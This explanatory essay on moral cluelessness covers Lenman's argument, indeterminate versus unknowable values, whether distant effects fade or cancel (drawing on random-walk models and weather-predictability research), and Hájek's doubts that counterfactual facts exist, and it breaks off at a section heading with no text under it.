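# Unknowable consequences and whether actions have a definite value

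## What is the difference between a value nobody can know and a value that is not definite?

In moral philosophy, *cluelessness* is the inability to say which of two actions has the better total consequences. It arises because an action changes what other people do, which changes what still others do, and so on for a very long time. After a few generations nobody can trace the effects, although they may be far larger than any the agent had in mind. Most philosophers who write about this treat it as ignorance. On their view, one of the two actions is better, but people cannot find out which. A few have suspected that there is often nothing to find out, because the actions have no definite total value to compare.

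James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) is the best-known modern statement of the problem. In its central story, which Shiller quotes in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects* (2021), a bandit named Richard raids a village in southern Germany a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. He kills everyone except a pregnant woman, Angie, whom he finds hiding in a house that is about to burn and spares on a whim. Lenman supposes that Angie is a remote ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Hitler would not have existed without her, so Lenman reasons that the millions Hitler killed are also victims of Richard's act of mercy.

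The story is less unusual than it sounds. Shiller points out that Hitler's family tree has on the order of 2¹⁰⁰ places in Angie's generation, vastly more than the number of people then alive. The same ancestors must therefore fill many places each, and most people of that era who had any descendants in the twentieth century had Hitler among them. A great many other rescues, then, also led to Hitler's birth.

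Lenman builds an argument against consequentialism on this. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), a handout for an ethics course, breaks it into nine steps, in substance these:

1. Actions that change who is later born, and actions among the causes of those actions, usually have enormous effects that nobody can trace.
2. Many of the morally weightiest actions change who is later born, and a very large number of trivial-looking actions are among the causes of such changes.
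3. So for all these actions the foreseeable consequences are a tiny part of the actual ones.
4. According to consequentialism, the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.
5. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly ever tell whether their most significant actions are right.
6. Hitler's starting the Holocaust changed, on a huge scale, who was later born.
7. So if consequentialism is true, people can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly.
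8. But people can tell that he did.
9. So consequentialism is false.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold, so a consequentialist who wants to avoid it has to give up a premise. Some question step 3 because they doubt that distant effects stay so large. Others change step 4 so that rightness depends on probable consequences instead of actual ones.

### The vocabulary

An example that Hájek (2024) uses throughout *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* can introduce the difference. Someone can either help an old lady across the road or go to the pub.

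*Consequentialism* is the view that whether an action is right depends only on how good its consequences are compared with those of the alternatives. For a consequentialist, helping the old lady is right if it leads to a better future than going to the pub would, and good manners matter only through their effects. The *total value* of an action is the value of everything that follows from it, for everyone and for all time, including the old lady's relief, the annoyance of the driver who waits for her, and what that driver's great-grandchildren do. One could define consequences more narrowly, excluding whatever results from other people's free decisions, so that Hitler's crimes would not count as consequences of Richard's mercy. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout includes this reply and the worry that it departs from the spirit of consequentialism. The reasons for giving to famine relief don't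 seem to depend on whether a drought or a corrupt government caused the famine.

Only one of the two actions happens. If the person helps the old lady, the trip to the pub has no consequences, so comparing the two requires a *counterfactual*, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if the person had gone to the pub, they would have run into an old friend." One action is *objectively better* than another if its actual or would-be consequences are better, whatever anyone believes. If the wait at the crossing delays the driver, and the delay leads through a long chain of events to a war that an evening in the pub would not have caused, then going to the pub would have been objectively better, even though nobody could have predicted it.

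People can't use facts like that to decide what to do, so consequentialists also have a measure that depends on what the agent believes or has evidence for. A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, such as a credence of 0.9 that the old lady will get across safely. The *expected value* of an action is the average of its possible values, each weighted by its probability. Suppose that a safe crossing is worth 10 and a fall in the road is worth −30 (the numbers are invented). With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, helping has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6. If the evening in the pub is certain to be worth 4, helping is *subjectively better*, meaning that it has the higher expected value. If the old lady then falls, helping will have been subjectively better and, without contradiction, objectively worse so far as these effects go.

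### Hidden facts and missing facts

A sealed jar contains either an odd or an even number of coins. Nobody knows which, and if the owner melts the coins down without counting them, nobody ever will. There is still a right answer, because the coins in the jar make one of the two answers true.

Did Sherlock Holmes have an even number of hairs on his head when he first met Dr Watson? The story doesn't give a number, and Arthur Conan Doyle presumably never thought about it. On the usual view, the question is *indeterminate*, meaning that no answer is true and there is no fact to know. As Hájek puts it, not even God could tell anyone the answer, and it would be odd to call a reader clueless about it, because there is nothing the reader has failed to find out.

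The difference matters to the person at the roadside. If the comparison between helping and going to the pub is like the coins, she may be making a mistake that no one will ever detect, and an all-knowing adviser could save her from it, so it makes sense for her to wish she knew more. If the comparison is like Holmes's hair, there is no mistake for her to make, and the adviser would have nothing to report. The adviser couldn't report a tie either, because "exactly as good" is also a definite result, and there is no fact to make it true.

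Lenman's argument is entirely about ignorance. Step 5 is that people cannot tell whether they act rightly, which assumes that they either do or don't. In a remark that Hájek quotes, Lenman does wonder whether talk of such vast counterfactual histories might be nonsense, so that "there is nothing here for even God to know", but he doesn't pursue the idea. Hájek's paper is largely a defence of that remark.

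Steps 6 to 9 would still be a problem for consequentialism if actions had no definite value, rather than a value nobody can know. The claim that there is no fact about whether Hitler acted wrongly is at least as hard to accept as the claim that nobody can tell whether he did.

### Why "nobody can tell" does not settle it

A value nobody can know and a value that is not definite look alike to the person choosing. In both cases, the evidence doesn't settle the question, well-informed people disagree or have no answer, and further inquiry doesn't help. Neither this lack of progress nor the question's ordinary wording shows whether there is a fact to be found.

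Philosophers have long argued over this inference in the case of vague words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether removing one head from a two-headed man counts as decapitating him. No research will settle the matter, and the encyclopedia locates the trouble in "incompleteness in the question itself". *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (Wright 1995) describes a rival account, on which the line between the bald and the not bald is perfectly sharp, and people hesitate over borderline cases only because they don't know where it runs. Both accounts start from the observation that speakers cannot answer, but that observation doesn't favour either one.

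Even the Holmes example is disputed. In *Fictional Reality*, Blumberg and Holguín (2024) argue that there is a fact about how many hairs are on Holmes's head, and that no one, not even Conan Doyle, can know it. Their reason is that people can be curious about such things, and it is hard to see what they could be curious about if every answer were false or neither true nor false. This is a minority view, and David Lewis, whose account of truth in fiction they contrast with their own, called views of this kind absurd. But if competent philosophers can disagree about whether a fact is missing or just unknown in the standard example of a missing fact, nobody should expect to sort moral cases at a glance.

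The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* sets out a short proof that not every truth can be known. Suppose the number of coins in the jar was even and nobody ever finds out. Then the statement "the number was even, and nobody ever knows that it was" is true. But nobody could know the whole statement, because anyone who did would know that the number was even, and the second part would then be false. Anyone who insists that all truths are knowable therefore has to say that all truths are known, which is plainly wrong. So we cannot rely on that principle to get from "nobody could ever tell which action was better" to "neither was".

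The proof shows that "unknowable" does not always imply "no fact", but it does not show that total values are hidden facts. It produces only one peculiar kind of unknowable truth, a truth about ignorance, and a defender of the principle could limit it to plain statements such as "the number was even".

A better test is to ask what would make an answer true. The coins make an answer about the jar true, but nothing in the text or in the author's head seems able to do so for Holmes. To apply the test to the old lady and the pub, we have to look at what the comparison consists of.

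### Three places where definiteness could fail

An action's value depends partly on what would have happened otherwise. If the person helps, comparing her action with going to the pub requires the entire history that would have followed from an evening there, down to who would be born centuries later. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), assumes determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time and the laws of nature together fix everything afterwards. She holds that, on this assumption, exactly one history would follow from each sufficiently precisely described act. Hájek denies this, even under determinism. If he is right, the history that would have followed from going to the pub is no more definite than the number of Holmes's hairs.

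Expected value does not require that single history, only the probabilities of what might follow each action, but those probabilities may themselves not be definite. In the invented example, helping has an expected value of 6 if the probability of a fall is 0.1 and 2 if it is 0.2, while the pub is worth 4. If the evidence supports everything from 0.1 to 0.2 and nothing more exact, helping is better at one end of the range and worse at the other, and the agent can know this about her own state of mind perfectly well. Hájek thinks that "cluelessness" is then the wrong word and "indeterminacy" a more fitting one. Someone could collect accident statistics to get a better number for a fall in the road, but it is much less clear that a better number exists for the chance of an extra dictator in the twenty-second century.

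The remaining place where indefiniteness could arise is in ranking whole futures. Even if the all-knowing adviser described both histories in complete detail, somebody would still have to judge which is better. One might contain more people and the other happier people, or one might have less pain and the other more knowledge and art. There may be a correct ranking of any two such histories, or perhaps, for some pairs, neither is better and they are not equally good either.

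These failures affect different comparisons. Whether an action is objectively better depends on counterfactuals and the ranking of futures, not on probabilities. Whether it is subjectively better depends on probabilities and how good the possible futures are, and doesn't require counterfactuals. So a philosopher who gives up on facts about what would have happened can still use expected value, as Hájek does. A philosopher who gives up on definite probabilities can still believe that one action is objectively better, though that belief is of little use to anyone. If the values of whole futures are not definite, both comparisons may lack a definite answer. In each case, the fact could instead exist but be unknowable. There might be a correct probability that nobody can work out, or a correct ranking that nobody can recognise.

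### Theories that give consequences only some weight

Greaves argues that cluelessness is a problem for any plausible moral theory, because any such theory treats the goodness of consequences as at least one important factor, and nobody can take that factor into account if nobody can assess the consequences. Lenman meant his argument as an objection to consequentialism, and many later writers have treated cluelessness as a problem only for consequentialists. Hájek makes the same point as Greaves about missing facts, and cites some prominent non-consequentialists in support. John Rawls wrote that an ethical doctrine which took no account of consequences "would simply be irrational, crazy". Rosalind Hursthouse, a defender of virtue ethics, describes a surgeon who is sure that charity is a virtue but unsure whether the operation will help her patient or harm him.

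Suppose the person at the roadside has promised to meet a friend. On a typical duty-based theory, she should keep the promise unless breaking it would prevent something bad enough, and an old lady being stranded at a dangerous crossing might qualify. But if everything that follows counts, whether the stakes are high enough again depends on the driver's great-grandchildren. Giving consequences a small weight doesn't help much. If an action's distant effects are a million times larger than its near ones, a theory that counts all consequences at a hundredth of their value still gives the distant effects ten thousand times the weight the near ones would have at full value.

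Hájek grants that non-consequentialists have some advantage. Someone who accepts an absolute ban on murder can say that Hitler acted wrongly, whatever happened afterwards, and so has no difficulty with step 8. The difficulty returns if good enough consequences could override the ban.

Another way out is to count only the consequences that people can foresee. Lenman himself recommends this, so far as agents should care about consequences at all. But then he has to explain why the suffering of distant people shouldn't count merely because nobody foresaw it, and if there is a good reason, a consequentialist can use it too. The only people who avoid the problem entirely are those who agree with Kant that no consequence can ever override a duty, even the duty to tell the truth to a murderer who asks where one's friend is hiding.

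## Do the distant effects of an action fade or cancel out?

Lenman's argument works only if distant effects are large as well as untraceable. If the effects of helping the old lady shrank to nothing within a few years, or if the good ones reliably offset the bad ones, then her relief and the driver's annoyance would settle whether helping was better. Philosophers have suggested both that distant effects fade and that they cancel out. To test these claims, we first need to see how a trivial action can have large effects.

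### From a short delay to different people

Greaves traces the steps for someone who stops on the way home to help an old lady. For the rest of the day, both of them reach each point on their routes at a different time than they would have. They hold up some people by a few seconds and let others go ahead. This changes which buses those people catch and which acquaintances they meet. Some of the people whose timing has changed conceive a child that day. Many millions of sperm compete for the egg, and Greaves thinks that a delay of even a few seconds is overwhelmingly likely to change which one fertilises it, and so which child is born.

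Each parent has 23 pairs of chromosomes and passes on one from each pair, so one couple can produce 2²³ × 2²³, or about 70 trillion, combinations. Shiller gives this figure, which leaves out mutations and the pieces that chromosomes swap. A different sperm therefore produces, in effect, a sibling of the child who would otherwise have been born. Everything this child does is then a consequence of the delay, and so is the absence of everything the other child would have done.

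Derek Parfit made this point about ordinary actions in 1984. Lenman stressed the more obvious cases, such as killings, abortions and decisions to have children, which directly change who will exist. In Shiller's very indirect example, a choice of breakfast cereal changes what a flatmate eats, then the flatmate's dinner plans, and then when the flatmate's friends go to bed.

Shiller puts births at about 130 million a year, or some 356,000 a day, so on an average day about one in 11,000 of the world's roughly 8 billion people conceives a child. If the stop at the crossing permanently shifted the timing of just 100 people's days and never affected anyone else, we should still expect it to change a conception within about four months. The wait is probably much shorter, because the disturbance spreads from those 100 people to everyone they deal with.

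After that, the number of changed people grows by itself. In a population of stable size, each new person has two children on average, none of whom would otherwise have existed, so one changed person leads to two in the next generation, then four, then eight. If family lines never merged, 33 generations of doubling would exceed the present population of the world. Family lines do merge, which slows the growth, but the new people also delay, hire and marry other people, which speeds it up. The growth continues until everyone being born is someone who would not otherwise have existed.

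Shiller points out that the argument needs the further premise that a different set of people would produce a noticeably different history. If the replacements behaved much as the originals would have, every birth could change without making the world much better or worse. The premise is easy to accept for Hitler and harder to judge for a typical village. But the difference in value between everything one child does in a lifetime and everything the other would have done only has to be greater than the value of one old lady's safe crossing.

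### How fast small disturbances grow

Small actions can also have large effects by changing the weather, and this route may be faster. Rain and storms change the timing of people's days, so a disturbance that changes the weather over a continent also changes who is conceived there. Meteorologists have studied how quickly small differences grow, because this affects how far ahead they can make useful forecasts. They can't repeat real weather with a small change, so they run a computer model several times from almost identical starting states and see how quickly the runs diverge.

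In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), Selz and Craig compared runs of ICON, a physics-based model from the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology. The runs' starting states differed by a thousandth of the current uncertainty about the atmosphere's state. Within 12 hours, the energy of the wind differences between the runs grew about 100,000-fold, so the differences in wind speed grew roughly 300-fold. After about two days, the growth slowed to one doubling a day.

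Differences of this kind begin in thunderstorms and other places where moist air rises, and within 6 to 12 hours the clouds in one run no longer resemble those in another. Waves in the air and outflow from the cloud tops carry the differences outwards. The differences then grow to affect large pressure systems and eventually the weather of the whole planet.

Smaller errors grow faster, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. If every error doubled once a day, halving the starting error would always extend the forecast by one day, and good enough instruments would allow forecasts of any length. In ICON, each improvement extended the forecast by less than the one before. To use invented numbers, if the first tenfold improvement adds four days, the next two, the next one, and so on, then no amount of improvement can add more than eight days. Selz and Craig ran coarser versions of the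 model for 45 days from starting differences of many sizes, and the forecast horizon levelled off at about 12 to 13 days. They counted a forecast as useless once the differences reached a quarter of their maximum energy, so another threshold would give a somewhat different number.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues had reached a similar estimate in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), using the European weather centre's daily forecasting model. Useful forecasts then extended to about ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier, and a tenfold cut in the starting error added at most five more. One of their cases was a cold spell in northern Europe in January 2016, which the standard forecast made 15 days earlier had missed. When the researchers changed the starting state by a tenth of the usual uncertainty, one of the new forecasts showed slightly mild weather in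 northern Europe and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures were actually normal or a little warm.

Research with AI weather models has reopened the question of how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) adjusted the starting state given to GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, in small steps until its forecast fitted the weather that followed. Over 732 starting times in 2020, this cut the average ten-day error by 86%, and in a smaller set of longer runs the forecasts remained useful for 27.5 days. Nobody can forecast this way, since it requires knowing the later weather. But Vonich and Hakim infer that large weather patterns are predictable for at least a month, and that errors in small patterns may affect large ones only weakly.

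Some of the original gain may have come from compensating for faults in GraphCast rather than from a more accurate picture of the atmosphere. When the researchers fed their adjusted starting states to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the improvement peaked at only 21%, on day four. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) then left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast instead, and the ten-day forecasts improved by a similar amount.

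AI models also seem to miss the very rapid early growth of small errors. None of the six models Selz and Craig tested reproduced it in a physically consistent way. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, differences between forecasts spread to larger scales over time, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth poorly.

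*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the gap to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions. Pangu-Weather comes in versions that step forward by 24 hours or by as little as one hour. In the one-hour version, small errors grew much faster, much as they do in physics-based models, and the length of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. A model can apparently forecast well because its training left out the motions in which errors grow fastest. If so, its long forecasts are weak evidence that the atmosphere itself damps small errors.

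It makes little difference to cluelessness who is right about the limit, because someone who cares about the next thousand years has no reason to mind whether the weather becomes different in two weeks or in three months. Nearly identical states drift apart in GraphCast too, where Vonich and Hakim found that errors doubled about once a day after the third day. At that rate, a disturbance that starts out 10²⁰ times too weak to matter would take 67 days to matter. If small motions affect large ones a thousand times more weakly than people thought, that adds ten days.

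Nobody has measured the effect of a disturbance as small as one person crossing a road. The smallest starting differences in Selz and Craig's experiments covered the whole globe, and simulations are a poor guide to the effects of much smaller ones. Ancell, Bogusz and colleagues (2018) found in *Seeding Chaos* that any difference between two simulations, however slight, spreads through the entire model at many times the speed of sound. No weather system moves that fast, and the cause seems to be the way the model divides space into pieces for calculation. So the claim that a single footstep changes next season's storms is an extrapolation, though a reasonable one. The argument that small delays change which children are conceived doesn't depend on it.

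### Ripples on a pond

J. J. C. Smart, a utilitarian, wrote in 1973 that remote consequences shrink towards zero "like the furthermost ripples on a pond" after someone drops a stone into it. G. E. Moore had suggested something similar, more tentatively, in 1903. He reasoned that later events depend more and more on circumstances that are the same whichever action the agent chooses. After a long enough time, he thought, the effects of any one action are only "trifling modifications spread over a very wide area".

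The comparison with a pond doesn't fit the cases above. A ripple has only the energy the stone gave it, and that energy spreads over a longer edge as the circle widens. The difference between two weather histories grows by drawing on the energy of the atmosphere, which is enormous compared with the original disturbance. Likewise, the first changed child doesn't have to supply the energy for all the later changes. People go on travelling, working and having children anyway, and the child only changes which people do so and when.

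Moore is right that any later event depends on many things besides the action. Shiller replies that an event can depend on many things and still be highly sensitive to each of them. Hitler's birth required thousands of couples to conceive at exactly the right moments, and a change to any one of those moments would have prevented it. Angie's survival is no less important because many other conditions were also necessary. Moore wrote when people knew little about genetics, which may be why he missed this.

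Many effects do fade. A footprint on a beach is gone by the next tide, and it rarely matters afterwards which of two identical mugs someone used. But Smart needs the whole difference between the two histories to shrink, and to shrink quickly. If the difference in value were 10 in the first year and halved every year after that, the total for all time would be 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which adds up to 20, and the foreseeable first year would supply half of it. However, the number of changed lives rises with each generation until it includes nearly everyone, so the differences should grow over the early centuries. Even if an asteroid later ended human life on the same date in both histories, it would only stop new differences from arising, and the earlier ones would still count towards the total.

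These points do not refute a more careful version of Moore's idea. A disturbance can change the date of every storm next year without changing how many storms to expect. Shiller argues that history works similarly if the world is genuinely chancy, so that differences in the *probabilities* of large events fade even when the events themselves differ. That would be little help to someone who wants to know which action actually turns out better.

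### Do the good effects cancel the bad ones?

The other reassurance is that distant effects stay large but should nearly cancel out, because there are so many of them, some good and some bad, just as heads and tails nearly balance over many tosses of a coin. Greaves reports that Tyler Cowen considers this an adequate answer to cluelessness, at least for big actions, while Dale Dorsey finds it plausible but admits there is no evidence for it. Greaves herself thinks it is false, for a reason based on the theory of random walks.

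Suppose that choosing to help rather than go to the pub has *n* distant effects. Each is equally likely to make the world better or worse by 1 unit, independently of the others. With two effects, the four equally likely sums are +2, 0, 0 and −2. Their average is 0, but their average *distance* from 0 is (2 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 4 = 1. With four effects, the average distance is 1.5. So the average distance from 0 grows as effects are added, but more slowly than *n*.

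To get the general rule, square the sum. The square contains each effect multiplied by itself, which always gives 1, and each effect multiplied by every other one, which gives +1 as often as −1 and averages out to 0. The average of S² is therefore *n*. Its square root, √*n*, is the *standard deviation* of S, the usual measure of how widely the sum varies. The average distance from zero is a little smaller, and for large *n* it comes to

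average of |S| ≈ √(2*n*/π) ≈ 0.8 × √*n*.

A million effects therefore have a typical sum of about 0.8 × 1,000 = 800. If the old lady's safe crossing gives helping a foreseeable advantage of 10, helping is better overall unless the distant effects sum to less than −10. The standard deviation is 1,000, so −10 is only a hundredth of a standard deviation below the mean, and the probability that helping is better is about 50.4%. Without her safe crossing it would be 50%, so the crossing changes which option is better in about four cases out of a thousand.

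| Number of distant effects | Typical size of their sum | Probability that the option with a foreseeable advantage of 10 is better overall |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 80 | 54% |
| 1,000,000 | 800 | 50.4% |
| 100,000,000 | 8,000 | 50.04% |

Many of the effects do cancel here, so a million effects that could have added up to a million typically add up to 800. But the foreseeable advantage has to be compared with this sum, whose typical size keeps growing, even though the *share* that fails to cancel falls from 8% with a hundred effects to 0.08% with a million. The falling share is probably what makes the reassurance attractive. In the slides for a talk on cluelessness, Greaves distinguishes the average net effect, which is zero, from its average magnitude, which is far from zero. A random walk that goes on long enough returns to exactly zero again and again, but it is unlikely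 to be there at any given time. After a million effects, the probability that the sum lies within 10 of zero is less than 1%.

### What the calculation assumes

Greaves offers the model as a simplification. The figure of a million and the assumption that all effects are equal in size are both invented, but her conclusion doesn't depend on a particular number. Replacing one child with another is enough if the difference in value between the two lives is likely to be much greater than the value of the crossing. However, changing some of the model's assumptions makes the foreseeable advantage important again.

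When effects differ in size, the squares of the sizes add up, so a few large effects dominate. If one of the million effects is a war worth −10,000 or the avoidance of one worth +10,000, the sum is typically around 10,000 in one direction or the other, and the old lady's crossing almost never changes whether the total is good or bad. But later effects might instead be smaller, with sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If they all had the same sign, their sum would grow without limit. With random signs, the standard deviation of the sum never exceeds about 1.3, so an advantage of 10 nearly always outweighs them. Fading and cancelling together could therefore make distant effects negligible even with a much slower fade than Smart had in mind. However, effects on who exists give us no reason to expect even this slow fade.

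The effects also aren't independent in practice, since the actions of one child, or of one government, tend to go well or badly together. This usually makes the problem worse. If any two of the million effects have a 50.5% chance of having the same sign, instead of 50%, the standard deviation rises from 1,000 to about 100,000.

The sum of the effects would typically be smaller if they tended to undo each other. If one inventor is never born, someone else may build the machine a few years later, and if one applicant misses the interview, another fills the post. Such replacement is common and must remove part of the difference between the two histories. But for the typical sum to fall below 10, fewer than about 160 of the million effects could remain, so replacement would have to remove more than 99.98% of them.

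The model also assumes that good and bad effects are equally likely. If each effect had a 50.1% chance of being good, the million effects would add up to +2,000 on average, and helping would be better overall about 98% of the time. A very slight tendency, repeated often enough, is worth far more than the foreseeable advantage. Joanna Burch-Brown, whom Shiller cites, argues that people can know something about the typical consequences of *types* of action, even if they can't trace the consequences of a single action. But nobody has evidence that stopping at a road crossing makes later effects even a tenth of a percentage point more likely to be good or bad.

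Finally, the calculation assumes that each effect has a definite sign and size, even if nobody knows them. Each effect is the difference between what happens if the person helps and what would have happened if they had gone to the pub. A few seconds can change who is born, so the effects depend on the exact second they would have walked in, and "if they had gone to the pub" doesn't specify that.

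## Is there a fact about what would have followed from an action not taken?

The person at the roadside helped the old lady, so the evening in the pub never took place and has no consequences. Hájek starts from this observation. Consequentialists often say that the right action is the one with the best consequences. Taken literally, this means that whatever anyone does is right, because only the action performed has consequences, which are trivially the best as well as the worst.

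The usual solution is to consider what would have happened otherwise. The Swedish philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö counts an action as right if and only if no alternative would have resulted in a greater sum of welfare. Applying his test to the roadside case requires a fact about how much welfare the world would have contained if she had gone to the pub. Hájek argues that there is no such fact.

### How philosophers evaluate counterfactuals

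Most theories of counterfactuals use the idea of a *possible world*, a complete way for things to be, from the beginning of history to the end. Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) proposed that a counterfactual is about the possible worlds that most resemble the actual world, which is itself a possible world. On Stalnaker's original account, "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true when C happens in *the* most similar world where A happens. On Lewis's account, roughly, C has to happen in *all* the most similar worlds where A happens, and there may be many.

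Lewis allowed possible worlds to tie for most similar to the actual one because sometimes no single world seems closest. Bizet was French and Verdi was Italian. If they had been compatriots, they could both have been French or both Italian, and neither seems a smaller departure from the facts. The same goes for a fair coin that nobody ever tosses. In some of the most similar worlds where somebody tosses it, it lands heads, and in others it lands tails. Since neither result occurs in all of these worlds, Lewis's account makes it false that the coin would have landed heads, and also false that it would have landed tails.

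Stalnaker kept the single closest world, but in 1981 he allowed that it may be indeterminate which world that is. A counterfactual is then true if it comes out true whichever of the tied worlds is chosen as closest, false if it comes out false whichever is chosen, and indeterminate if the result depends on the choice. "The coin would have landed heads" is therefore indeterminate. But "either it would have landed heads or it would not have" is true, because each of the tied worlds contains one result or the other. This is an instance of *conditional excluded middle*, the principle that for any A and C, either C would have happened if A had, or C would not have happened if A had. Lewis rejected the principle, though he admitted that his verdict on Bizet and Verdi sounds like a contradiction (Stefánsson 2017, *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*).

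The choice between "false" and "indeterminate" affects whether she acted rightly by helping at the roadside. Suppose that some of the closest worlds where she goes to the pub are better than the actual world and others are worse. On Lewis's account, it is false that going to the pub would have led to a better world, false that it would have led to a worse one, and false that it would have led to an equally good one. Helping then passes Tännsjö's test, because no alternative would have done better. But anything else she could have done, including a killing spree, might also pass if its distant effects are equally open. If a right action must instead lead to a world at least as good as the one each alternative *would* have led to, no action is right. On Stalnaker's later account, it is indeterminate under either version of the test whether she acted rightly.

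Both accounts also need a suitable notion of resemblance. Kit Fine pointed this out in 1975 with the sentence "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war". A world where he presses it but a wire fails, and life goes on, resembles ours far more than a world with a nuclear war does, so overall resemblance makes the sentence false. In the roadside case, overall resemblance would imply that if she had gone to the pub, history would have gone almost exactly as it did. The huge distant effects of her choice would disappear simply because of how we had defined "would". Lewis replied in 1979 with a more technical ranking of worlds, which gives approximate resemblance little or no weight.

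In *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), Hájek argues that ranking worlds by similarity is the wrong way to decide whether a counterfactual is true, because it leaves out outcomes that had a real chance of happening. One of his examples is "if we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy". If Rome is easier to get to, we may be in Rome in all the most similar worlds, which would make the sentence true. Nearly everyone he has asked says it is false. He proposes that "if A had happened, C would have happened" is true only if the chance of C given A was 1 at a time shortly, but not too shortly, before A. The chance of heads given a toss was 1/2, so it is false that the coin would have landed heads if tossed. His proposal agrees with Lewis about the coin but does not rely on similarity.

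### Coins, lotteries and conceptions

Suppose the world is chancy, so that its present state and the laws of nature leave some later events open. If the person had gone to the pub, there would at some point have been a coin toss that never actually took place. Hájek finds it laughable to say that the coin would have landed heads rather than tails, or tails rather than heads. It would be just as silly to insist that ticket 17 would have won a lottery held later that week.

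Conception is also a lottery, since any one of millions of sperm could fertilize the egg. So there is no truth about which child would have been the first to exist because of her trip to the pub, and therefore none about whom that child would have married or what their grandchildren would have enjoyed and suffered. Twenty fair coin tosses have more than a million possible sequences, each with a chance of less than one in a million, and a few centuries of births and storms contain far more than twenty chance events.

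Hájek also gives a case with immediate stakes, in which a psychopath is thinking of connecting a doomsday device that will destroy the world if a fair coin lands heads and do nothing if it lands tails. It is true neither that billions of people would die if he connected it nor that they would survive, so a consequentialist who looks only at what *would* happen seems to have no objection to his connecting it.

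She could reply that connecting the device would certainly put billions of people at risk, and that this is bad in itself. Hájek answers, crediting Dmitri Gallow, that she then counts the badness of the risk but not the far greater badness of the deaths. She must either admit that the counterfactuals aren't true, in which case her ethics fails to condemn an obviously terrible act, or insist that one of them is true and explain what could make it so.

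### The same problem in a deterministic world

Determinism does not by itself settle what would have happened if she had gone to the pub. Under determinism, the laws fix the future given the complete state of the world at one time, but "she goes to the pub" does not specify a complete state. She could enter at 24 seconds and 17 milliseconds past 6:03, or a millisecond later. If such a small difference eventually changes who is born, the laws lead to a different future in each case. Hájek finds it as absurd to say that she would have come in at the 17th millisecond as to say that ticket 17 would have won.

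Hare's *Obligation and Regret When There is No Fact of the Matter* (2011) examines what people ought to do and regret in situations like this. Hájek borrows a simpler point from him, about a wheel of fortune with alternating red and black sectors. The exact force of the spin determines the result. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 40 sectors and the wheel makes about ten full turns. If it travels a quarter of one per cent further, it stops one sector later and the colour changes. Hare holds that if nobody spins the wheel, there is no fact of the matter about whether it would have stopped on red, because "if you had spun the wheel" leaves open how hard you would have spun it.

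A consequentialist might accept this and still hope for a definite comparison. Perhaps all the many histories that could have followed from going to the pub would have been worse than what actually happened, which would make helping better. This reply sometimes works. If a comet is certain to kill everyone tomorrow, the exact moment she enters the pub can't change much, and the old lady's relief may be enough to make helping better.

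With a long future ahead, the range of values is far too wide. Hájek imagines that entering at the 17th millisecond leads to a series of latter-day Buddhas and Einsteins, and entering at the 18th to a series of Hitlers and Stalins. He cautions readers not to take this too seriously, and the argument doesn't need such an extreme example. In the random-walk model, a million distant effects had a standard deviation of 1,000, against a foreseeable advantage of 10. If each millisecond leads to a fresh set of effects, the total values of the thousand ways of entering within a single second are spread over several thousand units. Some are better than the actual history and some are worse, unless the actual history is exceptionally good or bad.

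### Can we hold the rest of the world fixed?

Greaves assumes only that a *precisely* described act fixes a single future. Hájek replies that no description of one person's act could be precise enough. Even a description of the position of every atom in her body would leave out the driver, the weather and every couple in the city. The laws fix a single future only given the state of the whole world, and one person's movements are a tiny part of that.

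The natural way to work out what would have followed from an action not taken is to leave everything else as it actually was. People reason this way about bets. If someone turns down a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads, a friend might say, "If you had taken the bet, you would have won." The friend assumes that the bet would have made no difference to the toss. Philosophers associate examples of this kind with Sidney Morgenbesser.

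Hájek objects that an action affects almost everything. Any movement of the body disturbs the electromagnetic field, and the disturbance spreads at the speed of light. Taking the bet would therefore have influenced the coin, if only slightly, so we can't assume that it would still have landed heads.

This is a good objection to holding *later* events fixed, but Greaves only has to hold the rest of the world fixed at the moment of the act, before the disturbance has spread. We can take the complete state of the world at six o'clock, replace the state of the person's body with another exactly described state, and leave everything else alone. Under determinism, one future follows from this altered state, and it includes every influence the person's body has on coins and drivers.

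Hájek's other objection is harder to answer. In a deterministic world, the earlier state of the world led to her helping, so if she had gone to the pub, something else would have had to be different too. Lewis thought a "small miracle", a local breach of the laws, would have occurred shortly before her choice. Cian Dorr thinks the laws would have held and the whole past, back to the Big Bang, would have been very slightly different. Hájek finds Dorr's view more plausible, and on that view hardly anything stays exactly as it was. On either view, many different changes could have led her to the pub. One neuron could have fired instead of another, or a moment earlier. Hájek compares this to seeing someone in the Colosseum, which doesn't tell you which road they took to Rome.

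A defender of Greaves could lay down a rule, such as "change only these neurons, at exactly six o'clock". Given that rule and determinism, there is a fact about whether helping was better. But a rule that puts the change one second later would produce a different future, and might reverse the verdict. Nothing about the old lady, the pub or welfare favours either rule. So a rule can make Greaves's assumption true by definition, but then which action was right depends on an arbitrary detail of the rule.

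### Does the argument prove too much?

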